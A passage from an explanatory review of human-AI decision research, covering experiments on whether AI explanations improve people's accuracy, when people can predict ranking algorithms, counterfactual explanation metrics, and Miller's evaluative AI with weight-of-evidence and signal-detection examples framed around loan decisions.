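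On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, which was better than either people or the AI did alone. When they also saw an explanation of the answer, they scored 88%. No explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing just the answer and confidence in any of the three tasks. The explanations generally made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

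For the book reviews, however, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's errors were easy for people to see, so the researchers suspect that participants learned to rely on it less.

Bansal and colleagues also tried explanations that argued for the alternative whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final accuracy did not improve. Even so, on the beer reviews, 70% found the AI useful when a person had chosen the highlighted phrases for these explanations, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

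### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments have mostly found similar effects. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI that combined an assessment of the photos with one of the technical data. Written explanations led people to accept right advice more often (74.6%, up from 69.9%). People rejected wrong advice less often (37.7%, down from 40.0%), but this difference could be due to chance.

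Explanations did improve accuracy in this experiment. The AI was right 75% of the time, so these rates would mean an increase from about 62% to 65%, assuming that participants got the right answer whenever they rejected wrong advice. But they would have reached 75% by always accepting the advice. As in the studies that Bansal and colleagues criticised, an explanation could help just by making people agree more often with an AI that was more accurate than they were.

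Some participants also saw whether the photo and data assessments agreed. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not they agreed, but people accepted its advice more often when they did. Seeing a disagreement did not change their decisions. A true detail about how a model works can therefore persuade people even when it is unrelated to whether the model is right.

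Mishra and colleagues cite two reviews of multiple experiments. One, covering 106 experiments, found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. The other found that AI advice improved people's performance, but that adding explanations did not improve it further. Some explanations may still work well in particular settings, since these results are averages.

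*AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites an experiment in which causal explanations helped people recognise when an AI was wrong. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), explanations in another study increased trust in both right and wrong suggestions, but links to sources helped people accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. The same paper describes a theory that could account for the difference, which is that explanations reduce over-reliance only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it.

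This would also fit the book reviews, where people could easily see the errors themselves. Similarly, an applicant can check a missed payment against her bank statement if the letter names the month.

Experiments also need a group that gets no explanation. Otherwise, researchers may find that one explanation is better than another without noticing that both are useless. Winikoff included such a group and found that full explanations can lower people's confidence.

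### When people can predict a complex algorithm

Although Röber and colleagues found no explanation that helped people predict their model's output, people can predict some very complex systems. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, propose that this requires three properties:

- Available: the idea behind the algorithm comes readily to mind.
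- Compact: people can think of it as a single idea.
- Aligned: the algorithm applies the idea much as people would.

They tested this on 1,250 people, using 25 algorithms that rank political posts on social media. Participants saw a feed that one of the algorithms had sorted, but got no description of how it worked. They then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher, first with feedback and then without.

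| What the algorithm ranked posts by | Property it lacked |
|---|---|
| Writing quality, as judged by GPT-4o, a large language model | None |
| Commas as a share of all punctuation | Available |
| Writing quality or its opposite, depending on the number of likes | Compact |
| Number of likes, with random errors added | Aligned |

Participants predicted 85% of the rankings correctly when the algorithm had all three properties and 54% when it lacked at least one, compared with 50% for guessing. They predicted 79.6% correctly for the hardest algorithm with all three properties and 61.6% for the easiest of the others. The complexity of the computation mattered much less. For example, few people think of counting commas, although it is trivial for a computer. A language model's rankings of writing quality take far more computation, but they are close enough to most people's own rankings for people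 to predict them.

However, correct predictions do not prove that someone has understood the algorithm. One participant put the shorter post first and was right 87% of the time, although the algorithm used a ratio of likes, retweets and views. The two rules happened to give similar rankings for that set of posts. An applicant could predict a lender's decisions from people's incomes without realising that the model used their postcodes, if people with higher incomes lived in richer postcodes. To expose the error, the lender would have to ask the applicant to predict the decision for someone with a high income in a poor postcode.

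The experiment used only political posts, and the researchers themselves decided which algorithms had each property. They also say that detecting errors is a different task, which may require knowing more about an algorithm's internals. Someone who knows that an AI ranks posts by how factual they seem can predict most of its rankings without knowing which false posts it will rank as factual.

### Whether a formula can replace the participants

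Testing explanations on people takes time and money, so researchers often calculate scores instead. For counterfactuals, common scores include how many input variables change and how far the altered case is from the original. Search methods like the one by Wachter and colleagues are designed to keep this distance small.

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven of these scores with the ratings of 167 people. The explanations described changes that would make a model reclassify a mushroom as edible or poisonous, put someone in a different weight category, or change a prediction of heart disease. Each participant rated 12 of the 85 explanations on whether the model's prediction seemed accurate and on how understandable, plausible, detailed and satisfying the explanation was.

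Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with the average rating. This score compares how close the altered case is to real cases in its new category with how close it is to real cases in the other categories. The correlation was 0.307, so the score accounted for about 9% of the variation in ratings. Combining several scores didn't help much, and most of the combined models did worse than guessing the overall average for every explanation.

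Some scores correlated more strongly with the ratings within a single dataset, but in opposite directions for mushrooms and body weight. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people wanted few, small changes for mushrooms and fuller explanations for body weight. This conclusion assumes that they reversed the rating scale, on which 1 was the best mark, before calculating the correlations.

With only 25 to 30 explanations for each topic, the study could reliably detect only strong relationships within a topic. It also measured quality only through ratings. The results are good evidence that these scores cannot stand in for people's opinions, but they don't show whether a counterfactual with a good score helps an applicant get a loan, because nobody in the experiment was trying to get one.

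### Evidence for and against each option

Miller responded to the disappointing experiments by questioning how such systems give advice. Most of them recommend one answer and justify it. He compares them to a friend called Bluster, who always says what you should do and why. Another friend, Prudence, asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it. When he asked the audience at a talk which friend they would prefer, only three of more than 100 people chose Bluster.

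Miller calls a system that behaves like Prudence evaluative AI. In his example, a doctor examines a skin lesion that could belong to any of seven categories. The program narrows these down to three likely ones but does not choose between them. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, the program lists the evidence for it (the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding) and the evidence against it (the lesion's asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour). The doctor can examine the other possibilities in the same way.

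Miller's main argument is that a recommendation makes people fixate on one answer. Even a contrastive explanation only defends the recommendation, because it gives the doctor reasons against the alternatives but none in their favour. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who settled on one diagnosis did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions quickly chose a likely diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it.

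### Testing Miller's proposal

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a system of this kind using a quantity called the weight of evidence:

weight of x for h = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

- h is the possibility under consideration, such as default on a loan.
- x is one fact about the case, such as a missed payment.
- P(x | h) is the probability of seeing that fact if h is true, and P(x | not h) is the probability of seeing it if h is false.

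Suppose 40% of a lender's defaulters had missed a payment earlier, compared with 10% of the borrowers who repaid. The weight of a missed payment for default is log(0.4/0.1) = 1.39, using natural logarithms. If 20% of defaulters and 30% of repayers had an income like the applicant's, the weight of that income is log(0.2/0.3) = −0.41, which counts against default. If the two facts are independent within each group, their weights can be added, for a total of 0.98.

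A total of 0.98 multiplies the odds of default by about 2.7. If 10% of borrowers default, this raises the applicant's probability of default to about 23%. The loan officer would see evidence that mostly favours default even though the applicant will probably repay, so the program also needs to show how common default is.

Le and colleagues tested their system on 302 people, who judged whether the price of a house was low, medium or high. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence about it. Another saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw evidence for and against all three price ranges.

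| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and evidence about it | 74% | 18% |
| The same evidence, prediction hidden | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence about every price range | 53% | 24% |

People given evidence about every price range made slightly better decisions than the other two groups and took no longer. They were still vulnerable to misleading evidence. In a follow-up, everyone in this group chose "medium" for one house because the evidence favored it, but the right answer was "high".

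The result also depends on the AI's error rate, and this AI was wrong on half of the houses. If the AI were right in 80 cases out of 100, the same rates would produce at most 71 correct decisions with a recommendation and 70 with evidence about every option. People might behave differently with a better AI, but a design that reduces over-reliance is most useful when the AI makes many errors.

Miller's own later experiment found no significant gain in accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to decide whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. The AI was right 70% of the time. People who explored its evidence without a recommendation averaged 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

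Benk and Miller were mainly interested in how much evidence people needed before they said yes. They separated this from people's ability to tell the two kinds of puzzle apart:

sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

- H is the share of puzzles containing the theme for which the person says yes.
- F is the share of puzzles without the theme for which the person says yes.
- Z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1.

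A loan officer who flags 84% of future defaulters and 16% of the people who would repay has a sensitivity of 2 and a criterion of 0. A colleague who flags 93% and 31% also has a sensitivity of 2, but a criterion of −0.5. The colleague tells the two groups apart equally well, but needs less evidence to flag someone and so flags almost twice as many of the people who would repay.

People who saw an AI recommendation had a criterion 0.19 lower than people who had no AI. Adding an explanation and information about uncertainty made it lower by 0.34. Evidence without a recommendation did not change it significantly. People who knew more about the task were just as susceptible to the shift.

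Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias because measuring accuracy alone would not reveal it. The shift isn't necessarily harmful. Their participants needed a lot of evidence even without AI, so a lower criterion would make them miss fewer themes but report more that weren't there. For a lender, which error is worse depends on whether a bad loan costs more than turning away a good customer.

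### Effort and time

Miller anticipated the main objections, which are that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence too, and that comparing several options takes more mental effort than judging one. He cites experiments with "cognitive forcing", such as making people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. Cognitive forcing slightly reduced over-reliance, but participants liked it least of the designs they tried. The show of hands for Prudence is therefore weak evidence that people would want to work with such a system every day.

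Time was a problem in Benk and Miller's experiment, but not in Le and colleagues'. An extra 20 seconds per case would add about five and a half hours to a loan officer's work on 1,000 applications. In urgent medical care, even a short delay can be dangerous. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested AI support for such emergencies with trained staff. Their decisions improved when they received both a summary of the relevant information and a recommendation, but the summary alone did not significantly change their diagnostic accuracy. This may be because a recommendation that conflicts with people's first idea makes them reconsider it, while a summary lets them look for evidence that supports it.

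In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) suggest representing the evidence as formal arguments for and against each option, which people could then contest. They have not yet tested this on users.

Miller recommends evaluative AI only for important, infrequent decisions in which a person is accountable and has time to compare the options. He accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions made on a large scale. No loan officer weighed the evidence in the Austrian phone company's automated credit check, so the customer would still need an explanation of the result.
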